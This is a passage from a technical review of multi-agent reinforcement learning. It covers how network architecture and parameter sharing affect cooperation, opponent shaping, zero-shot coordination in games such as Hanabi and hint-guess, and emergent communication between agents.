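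POLA, or proximal LOLA, does this for whole policies. It penalises the difference between the old and new action probabilities, measured by KL divergence, and assumes that the partner updates in the same way. Zhao and colleagues prove that two agents with the same behaviour will still behave the same after an ideal POLA update, provided the best update is unique. Computing that update exactly is usually impractical, so they approximate it with many small gradient steps. The version in the table, outer POLA, penalises changes in the agent's own behaviour but assumes the partner takes an ordinary gradient step.

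With POLA, neural networks that had mostly defected under LOLA learned to cooperate with cooperators. They were less strict than tit-for-tat, cooperating 45 per cent of the time after being exploited. Agents using the transformed table also learned to do so, though less completely at f = 1.1, where they cooperated 87 per cent of the time after mutual cooperation but only 29 per cent after they alone had defected.

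The recovery shows that the networks could represent and learn reciprocity. LOLA also produced reciprocity when the policy was stored in a table. The failure therefore came from combining LOLA with a neural network. An experimenter who used only LOLA and switched from a table to a network might have wrongly concluded that neural networks make agents selfish.

Zhao and colleagues also tested agents with GRUs, which could use the whole history of play. At f = 1.33, LOLA agents sometimes learned to reciprocate but often learned to always defect. POLA agents almost always cooperated with each other and mostly defected against a scripted defector. In a three-by-three version of the coin game, LOLA agents soon learned to take every coin, and their later training was very unstable. POLA agents came close to the maximum cooperative score.

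These larger experiments are weaker evidence about parameterisation because they compare two learning rules on one kind of network. POLA also took 200 small steps per update while LOLA took one, so some of POLA's advantage may come from more careful optimisation. However, trying other learning rates for LOLA did not make it more reliable.

Agents usually cannot read a partner's weights, so they must model the partner from its observed moves. LOLA's behaviour may then depend on how the agent stores that model. When agents with plain tables modelled their partners with a neural network, LOLA still learned to reciprocate. When they used a slightly different, transformed table, cooperation after mutual cooperation fell to 23 per cent, compared with 100 per cent under POLA. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a network works well as the model because the partner's expected update is usually a simple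 push towards defection. Learning to reciprocate depends more on the agent's own parameterisation.

### Later work on shaping a partner's learning

Later methods mostly avoid calculating how a partner's weights will change. *LOQA* (2024) uses estimates of the partner's Q-values, the long-term payoffs it expects from its actions. Another method, Advantage Alignment, adds a term to the score an agent gives its own actions. The term multiplies how well the agent has recently done by how much its present action benefits the other player (*Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping*, 2026). The agent is therefore more inclined to help the other player after doing well and to harm it after doing badly. The formula does not include the partner's weights, so it does not depend on how the partner stores its policy.

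Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, tried to reproduce several of these methods before comparing them with their own. Their implementation of outer POLA agreed with the original code to within a billionth and reproduced Zhao and colleagues' published comparison. They reproduced LOQA's published result in the repeated prisoner's dilemma on one of three seeds with the settings in its paper, and on none of three with the settings in its released code. They could not reproduce Advantage Alignment's result on any of six seeds, but they had to rebuild that experiment without released code, so their version may be at fault.

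Their own method, DUOS, also specifies each update as a change in behaviour. After every match, a network trained in advance takes the agent's record of play as input and outputs how much to change the agent's tendency to cooperate in each of the five situations. A separate calculation then finds a small change in the weights of the agent's policy network that produces those tendencies.

In the prisoner's dilemma with T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, two DUOS agents cooperated in 93.4 per cent of rounds over 50 matches, and in 99.8 per cent by the end. Against a naive learner, DUOS ended up cooperating in only 16.4 per cent of rounds while the learner cooperated in 92.9 per cent. Specifying updates as changes in behaviour gives an agent more reliable control over what it learns, but does not make it cooperative, since DUOS also used that control to exploit the learner.

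Lee and colleagues' tournament included a variant of POLA that stored its policy in a table and modelled its opponent from observed moves. When it played itself in the prisoner's dilemma, it earned far less than DUOS and less than a comparable version of LOLA. The table left little distortion for POLA to correct, and each agent had only 50 matches to learn.

The coin game has too many situations for DUOS to specify changes in behaviour directly. Its update rule could only multiply an ordinary gradient step by a number between −1 and 1. DUOS learned to use about 1 everywhere, which made it an ordinary learner. Lee and colleagues think this restriction probably prevented DUOS from shaping its opponents. But the game changed along with the rule, so the comparison does not prove this.

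### One network for many agents

In all of these experiments each agent has its own policy, but in much of multi-agent learning many agents use a single network. *Revisiting Parameter Sharing in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) traces this practice, called parameter sharing, to a 1993 paper by Tan. Each agent feeds its own observation into the network and acts on the output, and training adjusts the shared weights using every agent's experience.

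When agents share weights, what the network learns from one agent's experience affects how all of them behave. If one agent is attacked and the network learns to retaliate, every agent will retaliate in that situation, including those that nobody has attacked. Two agents that receive the same input also have the same chance of taking each action. Suppose two agents see the same scene, with two doors, and score a point only if they walk through different ones. Without a way to tell themselves apart, the best they can do is each choose a door at random, which succeeds half the time. *Emergent Coordination and Phase Structure in Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the usual remedy of adding an identifying code to each agent's observation, so that agents with the same weights can take different roles.

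Agents that share a network can learn to defect, even though they always change together and so none can defect alone for long. The usual learning rules do not take this into account. Suppose every agent has no memory and cooperates with the same probability p in the game with T = 2, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −1. Each agent earns p points on average, so the group does best at p = 1. But when an agent estimates the value of its own moves, cooperating earns 2p − 1 and defecting earns 2p. Defecting looks better by one point at every value of p, so the shared network learns to defect.

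Much of the evidence for sharing comes from teams whose members all receive the same reward. *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative, Multi-Agent Games* (2021) trained teams to fight battles in the video game StarCraft II. On one difficult map, teams with a shared network won 90.6 per cent of battles, compared with 13.0 per cent for teams with separate networks. On an easy map, the figures were 100 and 99.1 per cent. *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (2020) found that sharing raised average returns in every environment except simple matrix games, with larger gains where rewards were rare. A shared network learns faster because it trains on every agent's experience, while separate networks each train on only one agent's. In a social dilemma, however, agents that learn faster may just reach mutual defection sooner.

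### A shared network in a prisoner's dilemma

*How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Weng and Lee, 2026) placed 900 agents on a 30-by-30 grid with wraparound edges. At every step, each agent chose one move and played it against its four neighbours. The payoffs were R = 1, P = 0, T = 1 + D and S = −D, so cooperating always scored D points less than defecting. Each agent saw its own last move and its neighbours' last moves, which is enough memory for simple reciprocity. All 900 agents shared one Q-network with a single hidden layer of 96 units.

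Agents chose moves at random, with probabilities that depended on the moves' estimated values and a temperature. If an agent values defection 0.1 points above cooperation, it cooperates 27 per cent of the time at a temperature of 0.1 and 48 per cent at a temperature of 1. Weng and Lee lowered the temperature steadily over 95,000 training steps and used the average temperature over the first half of those steps as their measure of exploration. They then stopped all learning and recorded how often agents cooperated over 5,000 further steps at a temperature of 0.1. They ran each condition with 30 seeds.

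Cooperation fell steadily as exploration during training increased, and it fell further when cooperating meant giving up more reward. Weng and Lee plot most of the cooperation rates and summarise them with a threshold, the largest D at which agents still cooperated more than 55 per cent of the time, which also fell steadily with exploration. The pattern held for populations of up to 2,500 agents and for different optimisers, discount factors and network sizes. Larger hidden layers increased cooperation when exploration was low, but cooperation was similarly low for all network sizes when exploration was high.

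Weng and Lee argue that the shared network cannot accommodate conflicting signals from agents in different surroundings and at different stages of learning, and eventually runs out of capacity, but their own design makes this hard to accept. The input is five yes-or-no facts, so there are only 32 possible situations and 64 values to learn, and the network has 770 weights. All agents also use the same weights and temperature, so they are all at the same stage of learning.

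A simpler explanation does not require sharing at all. An agent that cooperates loses D points now. If this raises each neighbour's chance of cooperating in the next round by δ, it gains (1 + D)δ points one round later. Counting only that round, cooperating pays when

γ(1 + D)δ > D

With D = 0.25 and the discount factor of 0.99 used here, δ must exceed about 0.2 for cooperating to be the better choice. At a high temperature, every agent acts almost at random whatever its neighbours did, so δ is close to zero and defecting is better. Once the agents have learned to defect, lowering the temperature gives none of them a reason to stop. An agent's incentives depend on how its neighbours respond as well as on the payoffs, and exploration changes those responses. Weng and Lee rule out incentives as the cause because cooperation fell while the payoffs stayed fixed, but this doesn't account for the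 effect of exploration.

### Splitting the agents into groups

To test whether sharing was responsible, Weng and Lee randomly divided the agents into ten groups of 90 and gave each group its own network. As exploration increased, the threshold for these agents fell at first, then levelled off and partly recovered. Weng and Lee conclude that limiting sharing protects cooperation.

Grouping made cooperation less sensitive to exploration, but the grouped agents cooperated much less to begin with. Their cooperation rate was so low that Weng and Lee had to lower the cut-off from 55 to 15 per cent to define a threshold within the range they tested. At 15 per cent, agents still defect in about five rounds out of six. When exploration was low, agents cooperated more with the fully shared network.

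A plausible reason is that separate learners rarely begin to reciprocate at the same time. When all agents share one network, an update that makes one agent more reciprocal also makes all its neighbours more reciprocal. When agents are randomly split into ten groups with a network each, the update reaches only about one neighbour in ten.

Grouping also changes the data each network learns from, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of sharing. The single network received 900 new experiences per step, while each group's network received 90. If every network trained on one batch of 256 stored experiences per step, the single network used each experience about 0.3 times on average, and a group's network used each about 2.8 times. The single network's store of 90,000 experiences covered 100 steps of play by 900 agents. If each group had a store of the same size, it covered 1,000 steps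 by 90 agents. This difference could matter, because a larger store increased cooperation at low exploration in Weng and Lee's other tests.

Two more conditions would separate these effects. In one, ten networks with different starting weights would each learn from the experience of all 900 agents, which pools the data without sharing the weights. In the other, all 900 agents would use one network that learns from only 90 of them. Giving each of the 900 agents its own network would show whether the decline requires any sharing.

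### More inputs and other graphs

Weng and Lee also gave the shared network two extra inputs, the current temperature and a rough indicator of training progress. Temperature alone helped a little at low and moderate exploration, but made cooperation worse than in the original at high exploration. The progress indicator alone helped only within a narrow range. With both inputs, cooperation stayed stable and rose slightly as exploration increased.

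They conclude that agents failed to cooperate partly because they could not observe how learning was changing around them. But the temperature falls linearly during training, so in any single run it already shows how far training has gone. Adding the progress indicator therefore gives the network almost no new information, yet it changed the outcome considerably. The form of the inputs may matter as much as their content, as it does when the same policy is stored in two different tables.

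The shape of the interaction graph also affected cooperation in one case. Agents had about four neighbours on every graph, and cooperation was nearly the same on the grid, a graph divided into modules and a random graph where every agent had exactly four neighbours. It was low at every level of exploration on a small-world graph, which adds long-range links. According to the paper's abstract, random networks eliminate cooperation, but the results show this only for the small-world graph. The agents' inputs may also have differed on that graph, because small-world graphs usually give some agents more neighbours than others and the neural network accepts exactly four neighbours' moves.

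### Transformers whose agents all act alike

Agents with shared weights can also act alike when they should act differently. In *Permutation Robustness Is Not Enough*, Thakur and Singhal (2026) studied a transformer that controls a whole team. The agents move around a plane with one landmark per agent and share a reward for covering the landmarks, so they need to spread out. The transformer receives their observations as a list, with learned codes for each agent's identity and position in the list.

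This makes the team's actions depend on the arbitrary order in which the agents are listed. When Thakur and Singhal shuffled the list, three-agent teams changed 49.8 per cent of their preferred actions, although the agents' surroundings were the same. To prevent this, they added a training penalty for any difference between the policy's outputs for the original and shuffled lists. A policy can avoid the penalty by responding to each agent's surroundings regardless of its place in the list, but also by giving every agent the same output.

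| Three agents, average of three seeds | No penalty | Weak penalty (0.01) | Stronger penalty (0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions changed by shuffling | 49.8% | 19.6% | 11.2% |
| Steps on which all agents chose the same action | 18.7% | 73.9% | 87.8% |
| Return (higher is better) | −34.7 | −41.8 | −34.1 |

The penalty made the teams less sensitive to order largely by making their members act alike. Adding a term that rewarded differences between agents barely helped, and all three still chose the same action on 82.6 per cent of steps. With the stronger penalty, the average return varied widely between seeds but was as good as with no penalty, so the team's score would not have revealed the problem.

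In a four-agent test with a single seed, the weak penalty led every agent to choose the same single action throughout the evaluation. That team had the best return of the six tested, at −28.0, compared with −58.4 without a penalty, although the paper's text lists a different team, with a return of −43.1, as the best. Because a team that never varied its action had the best return, returns at this level are weak evidence of coordination.

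The collapse came mainly from the penalty, since three-agent teams with the same transformer and no penalty usually chose different actions. These agents had a common goal and no reason to exploit one another. In a social dilemma, though, experimenters could mistake a network that cooperated whatever its input for a population of reciprocators, unless they also tested it against a defector.

### Sharing and specialisation

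An identifying code removes the limit on what a shared network can represent. Loussouarn, Nayak and Leung (2026), in *Single or Multiple Policies for Phase-Structured Reinforcement Learning?*, prove a similar result for one agent whose task passes through known phases. If the networks are unrestricted, a single policy that is given the current phase can do anything that a set of specialists, one per phase, can do, so any difference in performance must come from learning.

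Loussouarn and colleagues find that specialists do better when phases are long and very different from one another, provided there is enough data for each. If four specialists split a fixed amount of experience evenly, each learns from only a quarter of it. A specialist can also fail to account for the situation it leaves to the next one. If the same reasoning applies to agents instead of phases, separate networks should help most when agents need very different behaviour and have plenty of experience, and sharing should help most when experience is scarce. The study did not test groups of agents, in which each agent's partners also learn.

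Several recent methods share only part of a network. Kim, Oh and Kim (2026) say in *Prism* that fully shared networks often make agents behave alike. Their method breaks each shared layer into basic patterns common to all agents, and each agent learns how strongly to use each pattern. *Heterogeneity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead measures how much agents differ and periodically regroups them so that similar agents share a network. Both methods aim to improve performance with less data or computation. Either could be tried on Weng and Lee's grid to see how cooperation changes between full sharing and none.

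The same choice arises for teams of language models. *UnityMAS-O* (2026), a system for training such teams, can use one model for all roles, a separate model for each role, or a shared model for related roles only. Separate models encourage specialisation but need more memory and computation. Many experiments on cooperation between language models use copies of a single model, which share every weight and do not learn during play. Such copies can still behave differently if they receive different inputs, as they did in Liu and colleagues' trust games when one saw more of the past than the other.

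## Attention and coordination with unfamiliar partners

Agents that train together can fail to coordinate with unfamiliar partners, even in a game where nobody gains by defecting. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a game in which two players who cannot communicate each pull one of ten levers and score only if they pull the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Two agents that train together settle on one of the nine and score 1 every time, but another pair may settle on a different one. Agents from different pairs match only about one time in nine, for an average of 0.11 points. If both had learned to pull the tenth lever, they would have scored 0.9 every time.

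Pulling a particular 1-point lever is an arbitrary convention. It works because both players follow it, and eight others would have worked as well. Researchers test how far agents depend on such conventions by comparing self-play, in which agents play with their training partners, with cross-play, in which they play with agents from separate training runs. The runs may differ only in their random seed.

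Agents can do much worse with unfamiliar partners than with the partners they trained with. In the card game Hanabi, players see each other's cards but not their own, and give hints about colour or rank so that the team can play its cards in the right order. Hu and colleagues trained agents with a strong self-play method, the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD). Out of a maximum of 25 points, the agents averaged 23.97 with their training partners and 2.52 with other agents trained by the same method. In one case, an agent hinted a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", but its new partner played its second card.

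### The hint-guess game

In *Learning to Coordinate with Humans using Action Features*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2022) tested whether network architecture affects which conventions agents learn. In their game, hint-guess, each card has a number from 1 to 3 and a letter from A to C. A hinter and a guesser each receive five random cards, and both can see both hands. One of the guesser's cards is the target, but only the hinter knows which. The hinter shows one of its own cards, and the guesser then chooses a card from its own hand. Both players score 1 if the chosen card matches the target in both number and letter, and 0 otherwise.

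The players in hint-guess always receive the same reward, so neither can gain by misleading the other. The game can therefore show how a network affects conventions, but not whether it makes an agent more likely to cooperate when interests conflict.

Suppose each player has only two cards. The hinter holds 1B and 3C, the guesser holds 1B and 2A, and the target is 2A. Neither of the hinter's cards shares a number or a letter with the target, so the hinter has no similar card to show. The hinter shows 3C. The guesser can reason that if the target were 1B, the hinter would have shown the matching 1B, so the target must be 2A. Psychologists call this reasoning by mutual exclusivity.

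The opposite code, in which 1B stands for 2A and 3C stands for 1B, would work equally well if both agents used it. If each hand contains five different cards, the hints can be paired with the targets in 120 ways, all of which give a perfect score. Agents can also use a different pairing for every combination of hands, so two separate training runs are very unlikely to produce the same code by chance.

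### Five networks compared

Ma and colleagues trained five kinds of network by deep Q-learning in self-play. They shuffled the cards so that agents could not use a card's position as a signal.

- The *feedforward* network received all the cards as one long list and produced a value for every possible action.
- The *LSTM* received the cards one at a time. Its memory therefore covered the cards within one observation, not earlier rounds.
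- The *ordinary attention* network compared the observed cards with one another, averaged the results and turned the average into a value for every action.
- The *attention network with a linear constraint* also averaged over the observed cards, but then multiplied this summary by a description of each action's number and letter.
- The *action-input attention* network received one candidate action alongside the observed cards, in the same format, and produced a value for that action alone. The agent ran the network once for each card it could choose.

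An agent that acts at random scores about 0.28. This is more than one in five because a duplicate of the target also counts.

| Network | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | 0.85 | 0.27 |
| LSTM | 0.86 | 0.30 |
| Ordinary attention | 0.87 | 0.27 |
| Attention with a linear constraint | 0.76 | 0.26 |
| Action-input attention, all runs | 0.76 | 0.37 |
| Action-input attention, runs that matched similar cards | 0.82 | 0.77 |
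| Action-input attention, runs that matched dissimilar cards | 0.72 | 0.71 |

The ordinary attention network had the best self-play score but did no better than chance with strangers, so attention alone was not enough to coordinate with them. In this network, as in the feedforward network and the LSTM, each action is one of several outputs. The architecture doesn't connect the output for "guess 2B" with a 2B in the input, so it doesn't favor a code based on resemblance over any other code.

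The action-input network can compare cards directly. Each card is a list of six entries, with a 1 for its number, a 1 for its letter and 0 elsewhere. If the network multiplies two lists entry by entry and adds up the products, it gets 2 for identical cards, 1 for cards that share only a number or only a letter, and 0 for cards that share neither. Attention measures how well items match in much the same way, so this network can easily learn a rule based on resemblance.

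The linear-constraint network also received each action's number and letter but did no better than chance. It combined the action with an average over all the observed cards, whereas the action-input network could compare the action with each card separately. This probably explains the difference in performance. However, none of the five networks was a feedforward network that received the candidate action, so the experiment does not show whether a network without attention could have done as well with the same input.

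### Two opposite conventions

The action-input network's average score of 0.37 is misleading because its training runs fell into two groups. In one group, the hinter showed the card most similar to the target, and the guesser chose the card most similar to the hint. In the other, both chose the least similar card. Agents coordinated almost as well with unfamiliar partners from their own group as with their training partners. With partners from the other group, they scored close to zero, which is worse than guessing, because they systematically misinterpreted each other's hints.

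Neither group of agents simply counted shared features. Ma and colleagues tested the agents in four situations with an intuitive answer, including the two-card exclusion case. Agents that matched similar cards gave the intuitive answer every time in three situations and at least 92 per cent of the time in the fourth, which combined similarity with exclusion. Agents that matched dissimilar cards almost never gave it, but their partners still guessed correctly more than 90 per cent of the time.

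The architecture thus narrowed a vast number of possible codes to two, and chance in training determined which one the agents learned. This is probably because both codes use the same comparison with opposite signs, so small early differences could push the weights either way. Because of this narrowing, the action-input agents scored lower in self-play than agents with feedforward, LSTM or ordinary attention networks, which could develop private codes.

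The advantage also depended on the game. In a simpler version, both players held the same three cards, so the hinter could always show the target card. Feedforward agents averaged 0.87 in cross-play, compared with 0.47 for ordinary attention and 0.45 for action-input attention across all runs. Action-input agents that matched similar cards scored 1.00 with one another, but the 0.45 average again included pairs with opposite conventions. A designer who trained a single agent for this version and could not check its convention would have done better with the feedforward network.

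Such failures also matter in social dilemmas, because a misunderstanding can be mistaken for a defection, as happened with Lerer and Peysakhovich's version of grim trigger. A network that leads separate agents to the same conventions might prevent these mistakes, but it would not remove the incentive to exploit a partner.

### Playing with people

Ma and colleagues recruited ten university students and had each of them play 15 games as the hinter. The students then guessed from one another's hints. They received no feedback in either role, so they could not learn a convention during the experiment. The researchers also gave the 150 human hints to trained agents.

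Human guessers scored 0.75, and action-input agents that matched similar cards scored 0.77. These agents chose the same card as the human guesser in 80.7 per cent of games, compared with 40.7 per cent for feedforward agents, which barely beat random guessing.

The difference between 0.77 and 0.75 amounts to three games out of 150, so the agents did about as well as the students. All the hints came from ten people at one university, and the agents played only as guessers. The researchers tested only the action-input agents whose convention resembled the human one. Agents that matched dissimilar cards would presumably have done very badly, despite having the same architecture and training.

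In Hanabi, an agent that scored higher in cross-play also scored higher with human partners. Hu and colleagues had 20 members of a board game club play one game with a self-play agent and one with an agent trained by their own method, Other-Play. People averaged 9.15 points with the self-play agent and 15.75 with the Other-Play agent.

### How the input encodes numbers

In another version of hint-guess, each player held three cards, and each card had only a number from 0 to 19. Ma and colleagues compared two ways of encoding these numbers for the action-input network. A one-hot code has 20 entries, with a 1 in the entry for the card's number and 0 elsewhere. Under this code, any two different numbers are equally far apart, so 1 is no closer to 2 than to 19. A sinusoidal code represents each number by the heights of many sine waves at that number, which gives neighbouring numbers similar codes.

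With the one-hot code, agents scored 0.81 in self-play and 0.36 in cross-play, and did not form groups. With the sinusoidal code, they again split into two groups, with within-group cross-play scores of 0.92 and 0.93. One group sorted both hands in the same order and matched the cards by position. If the hinter held 1, 2 and 3 and the guesser held 2, 3 and 4, a hint of 1 meant 2, a hint of 2 meant 3, and a hint of 3 meant 4. The other group sorted one hand in reverse. Choosing the nearest number would have worked less well, because it would have left the guesser's 4 without a hint.

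A larger network did not make up for the poorer one-hot code. Ma and colleagues tried one or three attention layers, with one or four sets of queries and keys in each, and cross-play with this code always stayed between 0.36 and 0.38. A network can exploit only the similarities that its input encodes, so comparing architectures also measures how well each one suits the chosen input.

### Networks that respect symmetry

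Many arbitrary conventions treat equivalent things differently. In Hanabi the five colours are interchangeable, so a code that gives each colour its own meaning, such as red for "play" and blue for "discard", has 119 equally good versions with the colours rearranged. Other-Play discourages such codes by giving each agent its own random relabelling of the colours in every training game, so agents cannot know which colour their partners see as red.

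Muglich, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2022), in *Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination*, built the symmetry into the network instead. Given an ordinary network f, their version computes

S(x) = average over rearrangements g of g⁻¹ f(g x)

It rearranges the colours in the observation x, runs f, translates the answer back into the original colours, and averages the results over a chosen set of rearrangements. Applying two rearrangements from the set in succession must give another one in the set. Applying one of these rearrangements to the cards then changes the network's answer in exactly the corresponding way. The network can still respond to colour, but it cannot give red a special meaning that it doesn't also give to the colours that can replace red.

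This averaging also works on a trained agent, without changing its weights. Muglich and colleagues applied it to four kinds of agent, using ten of the 120 rearrangements. Off-belief learning, the most successful of the four, trains agents to interpret a partner's past actions as if they came from a fixed reference policy, which prevents the agents from developing private codes.

| Hanabi agents trained by | Self-play | Cross-play, original network | Cross-play, symmetric network |
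|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | 3.61 |
| Independent Q-learning | 23.15 | 10.53 | 13.62 |
| Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 | 16.48 |
| Off-belief learning | 24.20 | 23.77 | 23.89 |

The training and weights were the same before and after, so the improvement must come from the change to the network. The improvement was small compared with the differences between training methods. With the symmetric network, 82 per cent of SAD games still ended in a score of zero, down from 87 per cent.

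Symmetry cannot determine every convention. In hint-guess, matching similar cards and matching dissimilar cards both treat all numbers and letters alike, so a perfectly symmetric network could learn either.

### When training does the same work

In *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) obtained near-perfect cross-play in Hanabi with a standard LSTM. They raised the entropy coefficient, which sets how strongly training rewards an agent for varying its actions, from 0.01 to 0.05. Two-player cross-play scores rose from 15.45 to 24.45, while self-play scores barely changed, from 24.51 to 24.48. After training, the agents always took the action to which their policy gave the highest probability.

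Randomness helps because a partner that often acts unpredictably makes a private code unreliable, so actions that work without a code earn more reward. Forkel and colleagues prove that for policies stored in lookup tables, a high enough coefficient leads to the same symmetric policy from any starting point, though that policy may be poor. In another cooperative card game, Yokai, self-play and cross-play scores matched only when the coefficient was so high that agents could hardly learn.

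The network still mattered, because feedforward agents in Hanabi needed a much higher coefficient than LSTM agents to become compatible with one another. Forkel and colleagues suggest that feedforward agents need more specialised conventions because they retain only their latest observation and so must convey more with each action. Comparing the two networks at a single moderate coefficient would show a large difference in cross-play, much of which a higher coefficient would remove.

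More complicated networks can also make agents less compatible. Hu and colleagues trained Other-Play agents with a basic LSTM network and with three variants that added an extra layer, a connection that bypassed the LSTM, or both. The simplest agents cooperated almost perfectly with one another, and cross-play scores fell as the networks became more complicated. Each network had only three training runs, but the pattern makes sense if extra capacity gives agents more ways to form private codes.

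The choice between a GRU and an LSTM did not affect how well agents played with unfamiliar partners in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues, 2026). The study trained Other-Play agents for Yokai with 22 combinations of network and training details. Eleven combinations did well enough in self-play to keep, and all of them used one of these two recurrent networks. Agents averaged 4.89 points with unfamiliar partners trained in exactly the same way and 4.85 with those from a different combination. Feedforward networks scored too low in self-play to be included in the comparison, so the finding does not cover them.

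Most recent work on unfamiliar partners focuses on training. For example, *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025) uses the same convolutional network with an LSTM for its main methods, so differences in their performance are not due to architecture. *OvercookedV2* (2025), which introduces cooperative cooking tasks, reports no substantial gain from more complex architectures. However, performance improved significantly with added layers that process each square of the kitchen separately before the network combines neighbouring squares.

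*A Generalist Hanabi Agent* (2025) gives architecture a larger role. Its agents learned only by self-play but could cooperate with unfamiliar agents, whether those were trained by the same method or by entirely different ones. The paper credits a more abstract representation of the game and a network suited to it. As in hint-guess, the input and the network worked together, and the result does not show how much each contributed. *Generalized Beliefs for Cooperative AI* (2022) found that a transformer did better than an LSTM at the narrower task of predicting hidden cards when an unfamiliar agent is playing.

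### Conventions from language models

Agents can also coordinate with strangers without using a neural network to choose their moves. Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, asked large language models to write a game-playing program, test it against a copy of itself and revise it. The models were told that the program would later play with programs from other runs, but they had no access to those programs.

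In one Overcooked V2 kitchen, ordinary self-play agents scored 172 with their training partners and 36 with strangers. Programs written by Claude Fable 5.1 scored 200 and 196. In nine-card Yokai with perfect memory, programs written by GPT-6 Astra scored 7.5 and 7.3, while Other-Play scored 6.6 and 4.8. Some Overcooked V2 kitchens require players to establish a convention during the game, and the programs also did well in those.

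The language models probably contributed a shared bias towards conventions that seem natural, much as the action-input network favoured resemblance. Memory of the benchmark is a less likely explanation, at least for GPT-6 Astra, which could not correctly name any of the six kitchens. The results do not show how much the models' architecture contributed and how much their training did.

In Hanabi, Chirra and colleagues gave the models a written description of conventions that human players use. The resulting programs scored lower than the strongest trained agents in self-play and in cross-play between runs, but higher when paired with a bot that follows the human conventions. Agents from separate runs can agree on a convention that no human player uses, so a high cross-play score does not guarantee that an agent will play well with people.

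## Architecture and the languages agents invent

In hint-guess, players communicate with cards that resemble the things they stand for. In studies of emergent communication, agents instead start with meaningless symbols and build a code from them. Several of these studies varied the agents' network architecture.

### The speaker-listener game

The philosopher David Lewis described the basic game in 1969. A speaker sees an object, such as a red square, and sends a short string of symbols. A listener sees the string and tries to pick the object out of several candidates, or in some versions to describe it. Both players score if the listener is right. At first the strings are random and the listener guesses, but training reinforces the pairings of strings and objects that work.

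Any code that gives each object its own string can get a perfect score. *Catalytic Role Of Noise And Necessity Of Inductive Biases* (Kuciński, Kołodziej and colleagues, 2021) compares two such codes for four objects.

| Object | Compositional code | Scrambled code |
|---|---|---|
| Red square | aa | aa |
| Red circle | ba | bb |
| Green square | ab | ab |
| Green circle | bb | ba |

A code is compositional if the meaning of a message follows from the meanings of its parts. In the first code, the first symbol gives the shape and the second gives the colour, so a listener that has learned the first three messages can work out the fourth. In the scrambled code, the listener would have to learn the fourth separately.

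The scrambled code has a structure of its own. Its first symbol gives the shape, and its second is *a* for red squares and green circles and *b* for the other two objects. If all four objects appear equally often, nothing in the data makes colour a more natural feature than the one this second symbol encodes. Kuciński and colleagues conclude that agents will settle on shape and colour only if something about the network, the training or the data favours them. Agents are unlikely to arrive at a compositional code by chance. With two features of four values each, and four symbols available in each of two positions, only about one in 18 billion of the codes that give every object its own message is compositional.

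### Measuring compositionality

The most common measure, topographic similarity, tests whether similar objects have similar messages. For every pair of objects, researchers count the features that differ and the symbols that differ, and calculate the rank correlation between the counts. The compositional code in the table scores 1 because the counts match for all six pairs. The scrambled code scores −0.5. Its messages for a red square and a red circle differ in both symbols although the objects differ in only one feature, while its messages for a red square and a green circle, which differ in both features, differ in only one symbol.

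*Shaping Shared Languages* (Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and colleagues, 2025) points out that the measure can give a compositional language a low score if the speaker varies the order of colour and shape or has two words for red. The measure also describes only the speaker's code, so a high score doesn't mean that the listener understands it. Many researchers therefore also test agents on feature combinations that were absent from training.

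### Less memory, more capacity

*Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog* (Kottur, Moura and colleagues, 2017) investigates under what conditions agents invent languages resembling human ones, in response to early reports that they had done so. In its game, the answerer sees one of 64 objects, which differ in colour, shape and style. The questioner has to find out two of the object's attributes, and only it knows which two. It asks two one-symbol questions and receives a one-symbol reply to each. Both agents used LSTMs.

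| Questioner's symbols | Answerer's symbols | Answerer's memory | Both attributes right, unseen objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64 | Kept | 25.6% |
| 3 | 12 | Kept | 38.5% |
| 3 | 4 | Removed | 74.4% |

The agents were perfect on the training objects in all three settings. With 64 symbols, the answerer mostly ignored the questions and gave each object its own name, which was useless for objects it had never named. With 12 symbols, the agents had exactly one for each attribute value, but they didn't use them that way. The questioner used its first question to convey the whole task. The answerer used its two replies together as a code for a pair of values, so the same symbol meant different things in the two rounds.

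In the last setting, Kottur and colleagues reset the answerer's internal state at every step, so its reply could depend only on the object and the current question, not on the round. The agents then learned a consistent symbol for each attribute and, for each question, a consistent symbol for each value.

Kottur and colleagues also cut the answerer's vocabulary from 12 symbols to 4 in this setting, so the change in memory may not explain all of the improvement. The smaller vocabulary alone would probably not have been enough, because two replies, each chosen from four symbols, have 16 combinations. That is exactly the number of value pairs, so an answerer with memory could have kept its joint code. The test set was also small, and the three percentages correspond to 20, 30 and 58 correct answers out of 78.

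If restricting an agent makes its language more orderly, using a small network might too. In *Capacity, Bandwidth, and Compositionality in Emergent Language Learning*, Resnick, Gupta and colleagues (2019) expected a middle range of sizes to be best, because very small networks would fail to learn and very large ones would memorise. Their speaker had to convey six concepts with ten values each, a million combinations, in a string of 19 to 25 bits. Numbering every combination takes 20 bits, while a compositional code takes 24 because it encodes each concept separately in four bits.

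They varied the number of LSTM units, giving networks of about 72,000 to 1.5 million weights, and trained each version with ten seeds. As expected, they found a lower limit. Some runs with up to about 366,000 weights failed to cover the whole language, while larger networks almost always succeeded. But they found no upper limit. In a rare exception, one network with 971,400 weights memorised its training data and got every validation example wrong. Larger networks could also solve the task with fewer than 24 bits, which is possible only with a code that isn't fully compositional. Extra capacity therefore made more codes possible, but most agents still learned an orderly one when the channel had room for it.

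### Testing networks on ready-made languages

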